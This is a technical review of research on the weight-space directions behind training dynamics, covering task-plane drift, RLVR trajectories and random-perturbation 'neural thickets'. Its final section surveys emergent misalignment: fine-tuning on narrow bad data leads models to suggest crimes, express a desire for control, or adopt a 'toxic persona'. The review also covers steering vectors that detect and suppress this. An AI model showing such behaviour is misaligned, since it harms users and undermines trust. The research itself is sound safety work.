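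Some of this large fall may be noise. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do not report the ceiling, which is the overlap between two separate estimates at the same checkpoint. The chance level of 0.00006 implies subspaces of about 32 dimensions, several times the gradients' effective rank. If the drift measurement also used 32 dimensions, most of them held little except sampling noise. If five directions never moved and the other 27 came out differently at every estimate, the overlap would be 5/32, or 0.16, which is within the observed range.

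Their other test doesn't depend on that overlap. They ran recovery again, but at every step they projected the gradient onto a static plane and discarded the rest. After a network had forgotten how to sort, ordinary recovery brought its accuracy to 0.30. Recovery confined to the task plane from the checkpoint after forgetting reached 0.10, and recovery confined to the plane from before forgetting reached 0.07. Judging by their other figures for this task, the network began recovery at roughly 0.06, so training in the older plane barely improved its accuracy.

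This is good evidence that a static plane is not enough for the task, but it doesn't show why. The plane may have moved, as Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko conclude. Another possible reason is that the plane came from one task's gradients, whereas recovery trained on all four tasks. For the plane from before forgetting, the network had also already learned to sort, so the gradients mostly reflected its few remaining mistakes and may contain little information about how to learn sorting again.

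### The same experiment with LoRA

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko repeated the procedure with LoRA adapters on two pre-trained language models. They trained rank-16 adapters on DistilGPT-2 to sort and do modular addition, and rank-8 adapters on GPT-2 to reverse and sort, with three seeds for each. Recovery took 50 steps. The gradients again had a low effective rank, between 3 and 8, whether the adapters changed the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both.

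Here they measured how much of the recovery displacement each subspace contained. Besides the two task planes, they tried trajectory prefixes, meaning the span of the first few steps of the recovery itself. They also ran gradient descent confined to each subspace for 50 steps:

| Subspace | Share of the recovery displacement | Accuracy gained when descent stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100% | 0.060 |
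| Task plane, forgotten checkpoint | 15% | 0.052 |
| Task plane, before forgetting | 2% | 0.009 |
| First 5 recovery steps | 62% | 0.010 |
| First 10 recovery steps | 75% | 0.012 |
| First 20 recovery steps | 87% | 0.012 |
| Whole recovery path | 100% | 0.012 |
| Random subspace | 0% | 0.000 |

In their main text, they round the share for the first ten steps to about 77% and report a share under 2% for the plane from before forgetting. They conclude from this that the useful structure follows the path of training and does not lie in a fixed plane.

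The comparison favours the prefix over the task planes because the displacement includes the prefix's own steps. An intermediate task vector resembles the final one for the same reason. If all 50 steps were equally long and pointed in independent random directions, the first 5, 10 and 20 would hold 10%, 20% and 40% of the displacement. The measured shares are far higher, so the later steps did continue in directions that the earlier ones had taken. But the right baseline depends on the lengths of the steps. If the first ten were twice as long as the rest, they would hold 50% by chance. A fairer test would build the prefix from one recovery run and measure how much it holds of the displacement in another run that saw different batches of data. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do not report such a test. Nor do they report how far the recovery displacement points back towards the weights before forgetting,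 which would be useful because a fixed task vector would supply that direction.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko use the Krylov lemma to explain why the direction turns, but the curvature at the starting point also predicts little of where recovery goes. They computed the four vectors g, Hg, H²g and H³g at the forgotten checkpoint, using small finite steps to estimate the products with the Hessian. Together these contained only about 11% of the displacement, whereas the first five actual steps contained 62%. This does not refute the lemma, since four Krylov vectors need only contain the first four steps. They treat the Krylov basis as a diagnostic of curvature and rely on the observed steps instead.

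The results in the last column of the table fit their conclusion less well. Descent confined to the static task plane did badly in the synthetic network, but with LoRA it gained 0.052, nearly as much as unrestricted descent, although the plane held only 15% of the displacement. Descent confined to the recovery path gained about 0.012, although the path contains the whole displacement and so includes a point as accurate as the one ordinary recovery reached.

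They discount this result because descent behaves erratically when forced into a subspace that the gradient has already left, and because nobody uses the procedure in practice. Both points are fair, but the synthetic experiment, which they present as their central negative finding, uses the same procedure and is open to the same objections. The result for the whole path also needs a separate explanation. With plain gradient descent and the same batches, a run confined to the span of all its own steps would retrace itself, because projection would leave every step unchanged. So something in the setup must have differed, perhaps the batches, the optimiser or the basis. In their random-search experiments, the basis for the full path had only 16 dimensions, too few to contain 50 independent steps.

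The gains are also tiny. Ordinary recovery raised accuracy only from about 0.04 to 0.10, so all these measurements describe the very beginning of relearning. The LoRA runs do show that a model can learn well enough within a subspace that doesn't contain the path unrestricted training takes. The fixed view can therefore be useful in practice as long as a behaviour can change within a fixed subspace, even if ordinary training doesn't stay in one.

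### Training tasks one after another

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko reason that if a task's plane drifts, finishing one task before starting another should work badly, because the first task's plane will be out of date by the time anyone returns to it. They compared nine training schedules on the two language models and recorded accuracy on whichever task did worse. The seven schedules that trained both tasks together scored between 0.41 and 0.68 on DistilGPT-2 and between 0.78 and 0.94 on GPT-2. The two that trained them in sequence scored 0.00 or 0.21 on DistilGPT-2, depending on the order, and 0.07 or 0.02 on GPT-2.

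Sequential training was clearly brittle, but both views predict that. Even if each task had a permanently fixed plane, the network would forget the first task just as thoroughly if training on the second moved the weights along the first task's plane. Isolating drift would require returning to the first task and checking whether its old plane still helped.

### Larger models

A low effective rank is harder to establish in a large model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found effective ranks from single digits to the low teens. But they had gradients from only a few dozen batches, and a sample that small can have a low effective rank even when the gradients point in unrelated directions. Suppose 30 batches give 30 such gradients, and three of them are ten times as long as the others. Those three account for 300/327, or 92%, of the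 total squared length, so the effective rank is 3.

They therefore replaced each gradient with a random vector of the same length and repeated the calculation. For the feed-forward weights of Qwen-3B, the real gradients had a clearly lower rank than the random ones, but for Qwen-7B the two ranks were almost the same. Qwen-7B's gradients may still have low rank, but this sample can't show it. They also didn't follow a recovery run on any of the Qwen models, so their evidence for drift comes entirely from the small transformer and the LoRA adapters.

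### Steep directions are not always useful ones

Older work seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* tracked the training of ten-class image classifiers, where the Hessian has about ten eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Early in training, the gradient moved almost entirely into the span of the corresponding eigenvectors. After about 100 steps, this dominant subspace changed little, even though individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The span of the next ten eigenvectors drifted quickly. The paper suggested that learning might take place mostly inside the dominant subspace.

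Later experiments contradicted that suggestion. As Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, the loss often stopped falling when researchers kept only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace, but continued to fall when they kept only the small remainder. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average their weights. Updates confined to the dominant subspace made the loss stall or diverge.

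A loss with two weights shows how a gradient can point mostly in directions that don't matter much:

L(x, y) = ½(x² + 100y²)

At the point (1, 0.03) the gradient is (1, 3). The steep direction y holds 90% of the gradient's squared length but only 8% of the remaining loss, so removing the error in y completely would barely help, and the noise from training on small random batches keeps restoring some of it. Deng and colleagues prove a version of this for quadratic losses in many dimensions. When the steep and shallow curvatures differ enough, there is a range of step sizes at which updates in the dominant subspace raise the expected loss while updates outside it lower it. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the subspace is much more important for explaining how sharply the loss curves during training than for explaining how it falls.

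So a subspace can be stable over training and contain nearly all of the gradient without being where learning happens. The local SGD experiment recomputed the dominant subspace at every round of averaging, so an outdated estimate cannot explain its failure.

This bears on the task planes of Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko. A plane built from the largest gradient directions tends to favour steep ones, so it may miss the recovery displacement even without drift. To distinguish this explanation from drift, one could recompute the plane at every step and confine descent to the updated plane, a control they did not run. If recovery then succeeded, drift was the problem; if it still failed, the plane contained the wrong directions from the start.

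A network can learn within some fixed subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses the derivatives of a network's final weights with respect to its initial weights, which show how training amplifies or damps a small change to them. Restricting training to about 750 directions that it amplifies most, or to about 1,000 that it damps most, did not significantly harm the final test loss. Restricting it to directions in which training leaves such a change almost unaltered made progress impossible. The subspaces that allowed learning have hundreds of dimensions, and finding them requires information about a complete training run, so the result does not show that a behaviour has one small set of directions that a researcher can find early and reuse.

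### Reinforcement learning along a nearly straight line

The best evidence for a fixed direction over training comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did not study. In this method, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions, and the algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Several groups report that the weights move along a simple, predictable path during this training.

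Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the change in each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

They took only the first term, rescaled it to match the size of the full change and added it to the original model. Across a range of models and algorithms, the resulting networks kept an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) needed many more terms.

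Cai and colleagues found that the direction u₁ rotates during training, following a smooth and nearly straight path. From early checkpoints, they could forecast its later state with an average error below 5%, and they used this predictability to shorten training by a factor of up to 2.5. Because the direction changes, but predictably, the result supports a position between the two views.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, make the stronger claim. They treated each weight matrix as one long vector, recorded its displacement from the original model at every training step, and fitted a single line to those displacements. "Rank-1" therefore has a different meaning here. It refers to one direction in parameter space for the whole run, whatever the rank of the corresponding matrix. In three Qwen models trained on mathematics, restricting the weights to these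 lines preserved most of the gain in accuracy. The position along the line grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. For most matrices, a straight-line fit accounted for more than 98% of the variation in position (R² > 0.98).

A random walk would produce similar numbers. Suppose every update were a random step, independent of the others, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. Displacements from the starting point would still resemble each other, because they share steps. The best-fitting line would capture 8/π², or 81%, of their total squared length, and 84% of the squared length within the best five dimensions. The position along that line would follow the first quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. Wei and colleagues report that, for a representative matrix, the leading direction accounts for 81.4% of the variance within the best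 five. That share is no evidence of a preferred direction, and the reported R² is only slightly higher than a random walk would give.

Their evidence about effects is much stronger. They estimated each line from the first part of a run, extended it and tested the predicted weights without any further training. With a window of 75 steps, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was as follows:

| Model | Before training | After 500 real steps | Predicted for step 100 | Predicted for step 500 | Predicted for step 1,000 |
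|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 67.8% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 50.4% |

A direction from the first 75 steps was still useful at a distance corresponding to step 500, which random wandering would not produce. However, the prediction for step 100 already included 72% to 84% of the gain predicted for step 500, so extrapolating further to step 500 added only 3 to 6 percentage points.

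Beyond step 500 the predictions deteriorate, and for the largest model they end up well below the original network. This could mean that the best direction has changed or that the weights have gone too far along a good one. Lengthening the window from 50 to 125 steps raised the predicted accuracy at step 1,000 from 22.7% to 85.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base, but lowered it from 78.3% to 50.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base. These changes hint that the runs do not each follow one line at a constant speed. If they did, the length of the window would matter little once it was long enough to average out noise. Wei and colleagues conclude that the early direction is "not equally stationary across model families".

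Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, go further and deny that the path is linear. They fitted straight lines to the rank-1 part of the updates at the first 10 checkpoints and predicted the next 5. For more than half of the parameters, R² was below zero, meaning that the prediction was worse than guessing the average of the true values. This is a much harsher test than the one Wei and colleagues used, so the result does not flatly contradict theirs. If the true values are 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 and every prediction is 2 too high, R² is −1, even though the slope is exactly right and every prediction is off by less than a fifth. Chen and colleagues also extract the rank-1 part afresh at each checkpoint, so its direction can change. Their result is stronger evidence against precise linear prediction of individual weights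 than against the claim that one broad direction stays useful.

The type of training seems to matter more than these differences in method. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a line to the path of each weight and found strong linearity in 13 reinforcement-learning settings. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, R² was centred around 0.4, close to the average of about 0.44 expected for a weight that wanders at random. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's recovery experiments used examples with known answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, so their drifting planes and the straight paths of reinforcement learning may both be real.

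The difference may come from how far the weights move. Cai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights by 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Over a short enough path, the Hessian barely turns the gradient, so even a purely local direction will look fixed. If so, the straight paths are expected under the local view because the changes are small, and the direction should start to turn in reinforcement-learning runs that move the weights as far as supervised fine-tuning does.

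## Random changes to the weights as a probe

Researchers can also measure how far a network's weights can move before a linear prediction fails without training the network. They add random noise to the weights and measure how performance changes. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tried this on pre-trained language models and found that many of the randomly altered copies did better than the original on particular tasks. This is surprising because a random vector in a space of billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. If each task had only one useful direction, random noise should miss it.

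### Neural thickets

Gan and Isola drew a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight, and set

θ′ = θ + σε

The scale σ is the typical change to a single weight. At σ = 0.005, they made 500 altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, the share rose from 8% to 60%. They use the term "thicket" for a neighbourhood around the original weights with this many good solutions.

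They also ranked the copies on seven tasks and measured how much the rankings disagreed, using 1 minus the average correlation between them. This score rose with model size. They conclude that the copies are specialists that improve on one task and get worse at others. But a score near 1 means only that the rankings are unrelated, which would also happen if every copy were equally good and the results differed by luck.

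The method for exploiting the thicket draws 5,000 random perturbations with σ between 0.001 and 0.003 and tests each perturbed copy on 200 training problems. The best 50 copies then vote on every new problem. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. With the same training compute, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, though many of those comparisons were between a vote of fifty copies and a single answer. It failed on networks without pre-training and on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters.

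Some of the improvement was superficial. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 86.7% on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

### Hidden experts or votes

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reran the published code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and confirmed the gains, but they dispute the explanation. Their final accuracies were within 3.7 points of the original results on six of the seven tasks, and 6.8 points higher on the seventh, Countdown. In their main experiment, they left every weight alone and changed only the logits, the scores a network gives to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Each of the 5,000 copies had its own random offset for every token, and these offsets stayed the same on all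 problems. Selection and voting worked as before. They also tried voting alone, with 50 answers sampled from the unmodified model.

| Model and task | Original | Random weights, selection, vote | Random logit offsets, selection, vote | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
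| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |

The two kinds of perturbation were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six. Voting alone did about as well on the strongest model but worse on some tasks with weaker models, where selection helps remove unreliable voters. With OLMo on Countdown, voting alone scored 92.0% here, but Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8%. Their argument that the perturbed weights contribute something extra relied partly on that lower figure.

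Individually, the selected networks showed little expertise. The best copy on Countdown gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck could explain most of the difference. At an accuracy of two-thirds, scores on 200 problems have a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good copies could appear almost 11 points better than average. On a chemistry task with ten classes, weight perturbations raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 6.3% to 31.9%, the same score as always naming the most common class.

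Gan and Isola do have evidence that a single network can achieve most of the gain from voting. They fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on answers from its 50 selected copies, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% of the full vote. But fine-tuning produced this network, and good answers from another source might have worked as well. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist near pre-trained weights. They tested no language model above 7 billion parameters, whereas Gan and Isola found the densest thickets at 32 billion.

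### The best-of-N theorem

Even a small gain from a random change to billions of weights needs explaining, and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko offer a theorem. Near a checkpoint, a small weight change δ lowers the loss by about aᵀδ, where a is the negative gradient. If the entries of δ are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, this gain is the sum a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + …, and the variances of the terms add up:

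Var(aᵀδ) = σ²(a₁² + a₂² + …) = σ²‖a‖²

The number of weights does not appear. Now draw N perturbations and keep the best. A standard normal number exceeds t with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), so the largest of N lies near the t at which N·e^(−t²/2) = 1. The expected gain is therefore about

σ‖a‖√(2 ln N)

For N = 256, the number of draws in their LoRA experiments, √(2 ln 256) is 3.33. The exact average is about 2.83, so the formula overstates it by 18%. The formula becomes accurate only as N grows very large. Increasing the number of draws to 5,000 raises the exact average to only about 3.7.

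Random search can still work even though random vectors are nearly perpendicular, because a random perturbation is also long. In a network with 500 million weights, the typical cosine between δ and a is 1/√D, or about 0.000045. Because δ changes every weight, its length at σ = 0.0001 is σ√D, or about 2.2. The product of the two is the typical distance δ moves the weights along a, and it equals σ, or 0.0001. This distance doesn't depend on the number of weights, because the cosine shrinks by the same factor as the length grows.

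The search needs longer steps to do this. A step of 2.2 straight along a would gain nearly 8,000 times as much as the best of 256 random steps, if the loss stayed linear that far. Random search does get worse as dimensions are added when all perturbations must have the same length. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared perturbations of equal length in their small transformer after it had forgotten how to sort. Perturbations in all 500,000 dimensions raised accuracy by 0.003, while those within the span of about ten early recovery steps raised it by 0.090.

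The theorem also shows that if another task's loss depends on a direction b perpendicular to a, selecting for a does not on average move the weights along b. The typical accidental effect on that task is σ‖b‖, however large N is. More draws therefore increase the gain on the chosen task without increasing the damage to the other, at least to first order.

### Searching inside a chosen subspace

A researcher can also confine the noise to a subspace U of dimension r and see how well the search does there. If every perturbation has length ρ, its squared length is divided evenly, on average, among the r directions, and the variance of the gain is ρ²‖P_U a‖²/r. The typical gain is therefore proportional to

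‖P_U a‖/√r

which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call signal density. Extra dimensions that contain none of a make the search worse, so a small subspace that misses part of a can beat a larger one that contains all of it.

They tested this rule on the LoRA adapters from their forgetting experiments, using the recovery displacement in place of *a*. If that displacement has length 1, the first ten recovery steps have a density of √0.77/√10, or 0.277, because they account for 77% of its squared length. The predictions have no natural unit, so only their ratios matter.

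| Subspace | Dimension | Share of the displacement | Predicted density | Observed gain in accuracy | Gain divided by density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 recovery steps | 10 | 77% | 0.277 | 0.165 | 0.60 |
| Whole recovery path | 16 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Task plane and path together | 32 | 100% | 0.177 | 0.055 | 0.31 |
| Task plane, forgotten checkpoint | 16 | 15% | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.24 |

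The average gains follow the predicted order, but the last column, which should be constant, falls by more than half. The first ten steps should beat the task plane by a factor of 2.9, but they beat it by 7.2. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko point out that the first ten steps beat the whole path by about √(16/10), or 1.26, and the observed ratio is 1.23. However, that calculation leaves out the 23% of the displacement that the ten steps miss. Accounting for that part lowers the rule's prediction to 1.11.

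One likely cause of the mismatch is that the recovery displacement is a poor substitute for a. The gradient at the forgotten checkpoint is one of four Krylov vectors that together account for only 11% of the displacement, so the gradient and the displacement are at least 70° apart. The task plane is built from gradients at that same checkpoint, and since it has 16 dimensions and the gradients have an effective rank of 8 or less, it should contain most of a. The rule would then predict that the task plane does about as well as the whole path, which has the same dimension, yet the task plane came last. Moves towards the point where training ended seem to have worked better in the search, over distances at which the starting gradient was no longer a good guide. The score may also have contributed to the mismatch, since the share of fully correct answers need not follow the loss.

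Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also pooled about 1,200 individual perturbations from the six runs. Perturbations that pointed more towards the recovery displacement tended to gain more (correlation 0.52), and those that lay more in the task plane tended to gain less (correlation −0.40). Because the pool mixes different subspaces, these correlations may largely repeat the pattern in the table.

Evidence from a larger model is mixed. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, searched subspaces of an eight-dimensional span of perturbations for changes that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown. Smaller fixed subspaces beat the dense search in two of four test windows and lost in the other two.

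### The scale at which weight changes act linearly

The theorem applies only where the loss is nearly linear. To find that range, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko evaluated the loss after adding a perturbation and again after subtracting it:

F₁ = ½[L(θ + σδ) − L(θ − σδ)]

F₂ = ½[L(θ + σδ) + L(θ − σδ) − 2L(θ)]

Here δ is noise of unit scale, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. Reversing the perturbation flips the sign of a linear effect but leaves a curvature effect unchanged, so the linear effect appears only in F₁ and the curvature effect only in F₂. For small σ, F₁ is approximately σgᵀδ and F₂ is approximately ½σ²δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian.

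The earlier loss ½x² + 2y² at the point (1, 0.25) shows the separation. A step of (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss from 0.625 to 0.85, and the opposite step lowers it to 0.45, so F₁ = 0.2 and F₂ = 0.025. For a step ten times as long, F₁ grows tenfold to 2 and F₂ grows a hundredfold to 2.5. The changes in loss for the two directions are F₂ + F₁ and F₂ − F₁, so both directions raise the loss when F₂ exceeds the size of F₁, as it does for the longer step.

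On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the linear part dominated near σ = 10⁻⁴. At larger scales, curvature dominated and random changes did harm. The usable range of scales also depended on the task. BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a passage) each had one, but ARC-Easy (school science questions) did not. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko describe ARC-Easy as dominated by concave directions, those with negative F₂, and say that random search there degenerates into noise. That is puzzling if L is the loss. When F₂ is negative, the losses after the two moves average less than the original loss, so at least one of the moves must reduce it.

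Within the usable range, a vote among selected networks gained about 10 points on BoolQ, while the best single perturbation gained 4.7. In six of 14 tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the best single perturbation gained nothing. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko report no comparison with voting alone, so Dufour and colleagues' explanation of thickets may account for much of the 10-point gain.

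The number of weights matters again when curvature is not negligible. Averaged over random perturbations, the second-order term is ½σ² times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. H has one diagonal entry per weight, so this penalty can grow with the size of the network even when the linear gain does not.

Gan and Isola worked far outside this range, at scales 10 to 50 times as large as 10⁻⁴. Their selection and voting still raised the same 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.9% to 54.1%. The theorem therefore cannot be the main explanation for thickets, unless GSM8K has a much wider linear range than the tasks Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured.

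Dufour and colleagues measured linearity in the logits instead of the loss. They computed the Jacobian's prediction for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, then looked at the positions where a perturbation changed the model's top-ranked token. The table gives the share of these changes that the linear prediction reproduced:

| Scale σ | Changes reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
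| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The logits of this model still respond almost linearly to random weight changes ten times as large as those at which the smaller model's loss begins to curve. Model size may explain part of the difference, but a similar gap can occur within a single network, because the loss can curve even when the logits are exactly linear in the weights. The measurement also used fixed text, whereas when a model writes its own answer, one changed token can alter all the text that follows.

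If a loss were exactly linear, half of all random perturbations would lower it, for any network or task. A thicket density of 60% is therefore not far from what a linear loss would give, especially as Gan and Isola count ties as successes. The smallest model's densities of 0% and 8% are more informative, because they suggest that curvature has already overwhelmed the linear effect at σ = 0.005. On this reading, much of the trend with model size reflects how far a network's weights can move before performance collapses, and larger models need not have more experts around them.

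### What random search cannot identify

A successful random search does not reveal the direction that made it work. Dufour and colleagues compared the 50 best perturbations of OLMo on Countdown and found an average cosine of 0.00006 between pairs, hardly different from 0.00001 for random pairs. They take this as evidence against a coherent region of experts, but all 50 could still share a single direction. If the theorem held exactly and they had kept the best 50 of 1,000, each perturbation would have a component of about 2σ along a and a length of σ√D, where D is the number of weights. With 7 billion weights, the expected cosine between two of them would be about 4/D, or 0.0000000006. The pairs in their sample varied by 0.0046, so the test could not have detected this shared direction.

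Averaging the selected perturbations would in principle recover a, because the part they share stays and the rest cancels. But at this size, the average of 50 has a cosine of only about 0.0002 with a, and reaching 0.5 would take more than 500 million selected perturbations. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of the 50 best networks for Countdown, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 68.4%. This is consistent with a small linear gain and with most of the vote's improvement not depending on that gain.

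All of these searches also took place around one checkpoint at a time. The theorem requires a to stay fixed only while the perturbations are drawn, so it would still hold if the gradient pointed somewhere else after another hundred training steps. To test whether the useful direction lasts beyond the checkpoint, a researcher could keep the selected perturbations, train the network further, and check whether adding them again still beats adding fresh random ones on new problems.

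## Separate training runs that produce the same behaviour

Random perturbations only sample networks close to a single checkpoint. To learn whether a behaviour has the same direction across training runs, researchers fine-tune one model several times on different data, confirm that each copy ends up with the behaviour, and compare what changed inside them. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly.

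Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

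When separate training runs are said to share a direction, this can mean that the directions extracted from them have high cosine similarity, that a direction from one run works in another, or that the behaviour disappears when that direction is removed. Each of these claims needs a separate experiment.

### How similar the directions are

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) claim in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that separate fine-tunes share a direction. According to Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, they used rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5 models and found that a direction from one fine-tune could suppress misbehaviour in others trained with different configurations. The direction was a difference in means. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the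 cosines between runs were mostly above 0.8.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found similar agreement among three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. An index of how closely their activation shifts align was 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random adapters. This comparison rules out chance, but three adapters trained on good advice might also agree, simply because all three had learned to give advice. Syed ran a control of this sort for insecure code and found that training on secure code produced a direction with an effect size of exactly 0.0. An effect of exactly zero suggests that the secure-code adapter hardly changed the activations.

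Li and colleagues tested how far the agreement extends by adding a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and by rewriting the medical and taste data as requests for code with the same content. Training on the taste data also causes emergent misalignment.

| Model | Training data of the two runs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
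| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The similarity of the directions depended more on the format of the training data than on its subject. Directions learned from data on medicine and on taste in music nearly coincide when both datasets consist of ordinary chat, even though the subjects have little in common. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment carries over well to new subjects when the task stays the same, but much less to new tasks on similar subjects.

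Noise may explain part of the low cosine similarities, because changing the format also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, and a weaker behaviour gives a less reliable estimate of its direction.

Another possibility is that the runs learned different behaviours. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

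Wang and colleagues found both common and distinct parts in the activations of misaligned models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Other features depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

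A mixture like this can produce almost any cosine between two runs' vectors. If a share s of each vector's squared length lies along a common direction and the remainders are perpendicular to each other, the cosine is s. The same toxic persona could therefore make up most of the shift in two advice runs and very little of it in a code run.

### Why dissimilar vectors can have the same effect

Suppose an activation has two entries and a behaviour depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same effect, although their cosine is −0.8. If the behaviour depends only on the second entry, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have opposite effects, although their cosine is 0.8.

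In a real model, many different steering vectors can change a behaviour by the same amount. Let s be the gradient of a behaviour score with respect to one layer's activations. A small steering vector v changes the score by sᵀv. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 entries, so fixing the value of sᵀv leaves 5,119 dimensions of v free. Suppose two vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.3 with s and are otherwise unrelated. They are equally effective, but their cosine with each other is about 0.3², or 0.09. A low cosine between two steering vectors, for instance from different random seeds, is therefore weak evidence that they control the behaviour differently.

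Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's whole output. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect on the logits to first order. They compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but classifiers gave the steered texts similar scores for the trait.

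The paper's measurements do not support the claim about the whole output. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a vector perpendicular to the steering vector and equal in length changed the logits about as much as steering did, so these vectors did affect the later layers. The inference that most dimensions have no effect also relies on activations from 200 prompts, which cannot span more than 200 dimensions. The experiments do support the claim that dissimilar vectors can produce the same amount of a trait while changing other things about the text.

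### Swapping directions between runs

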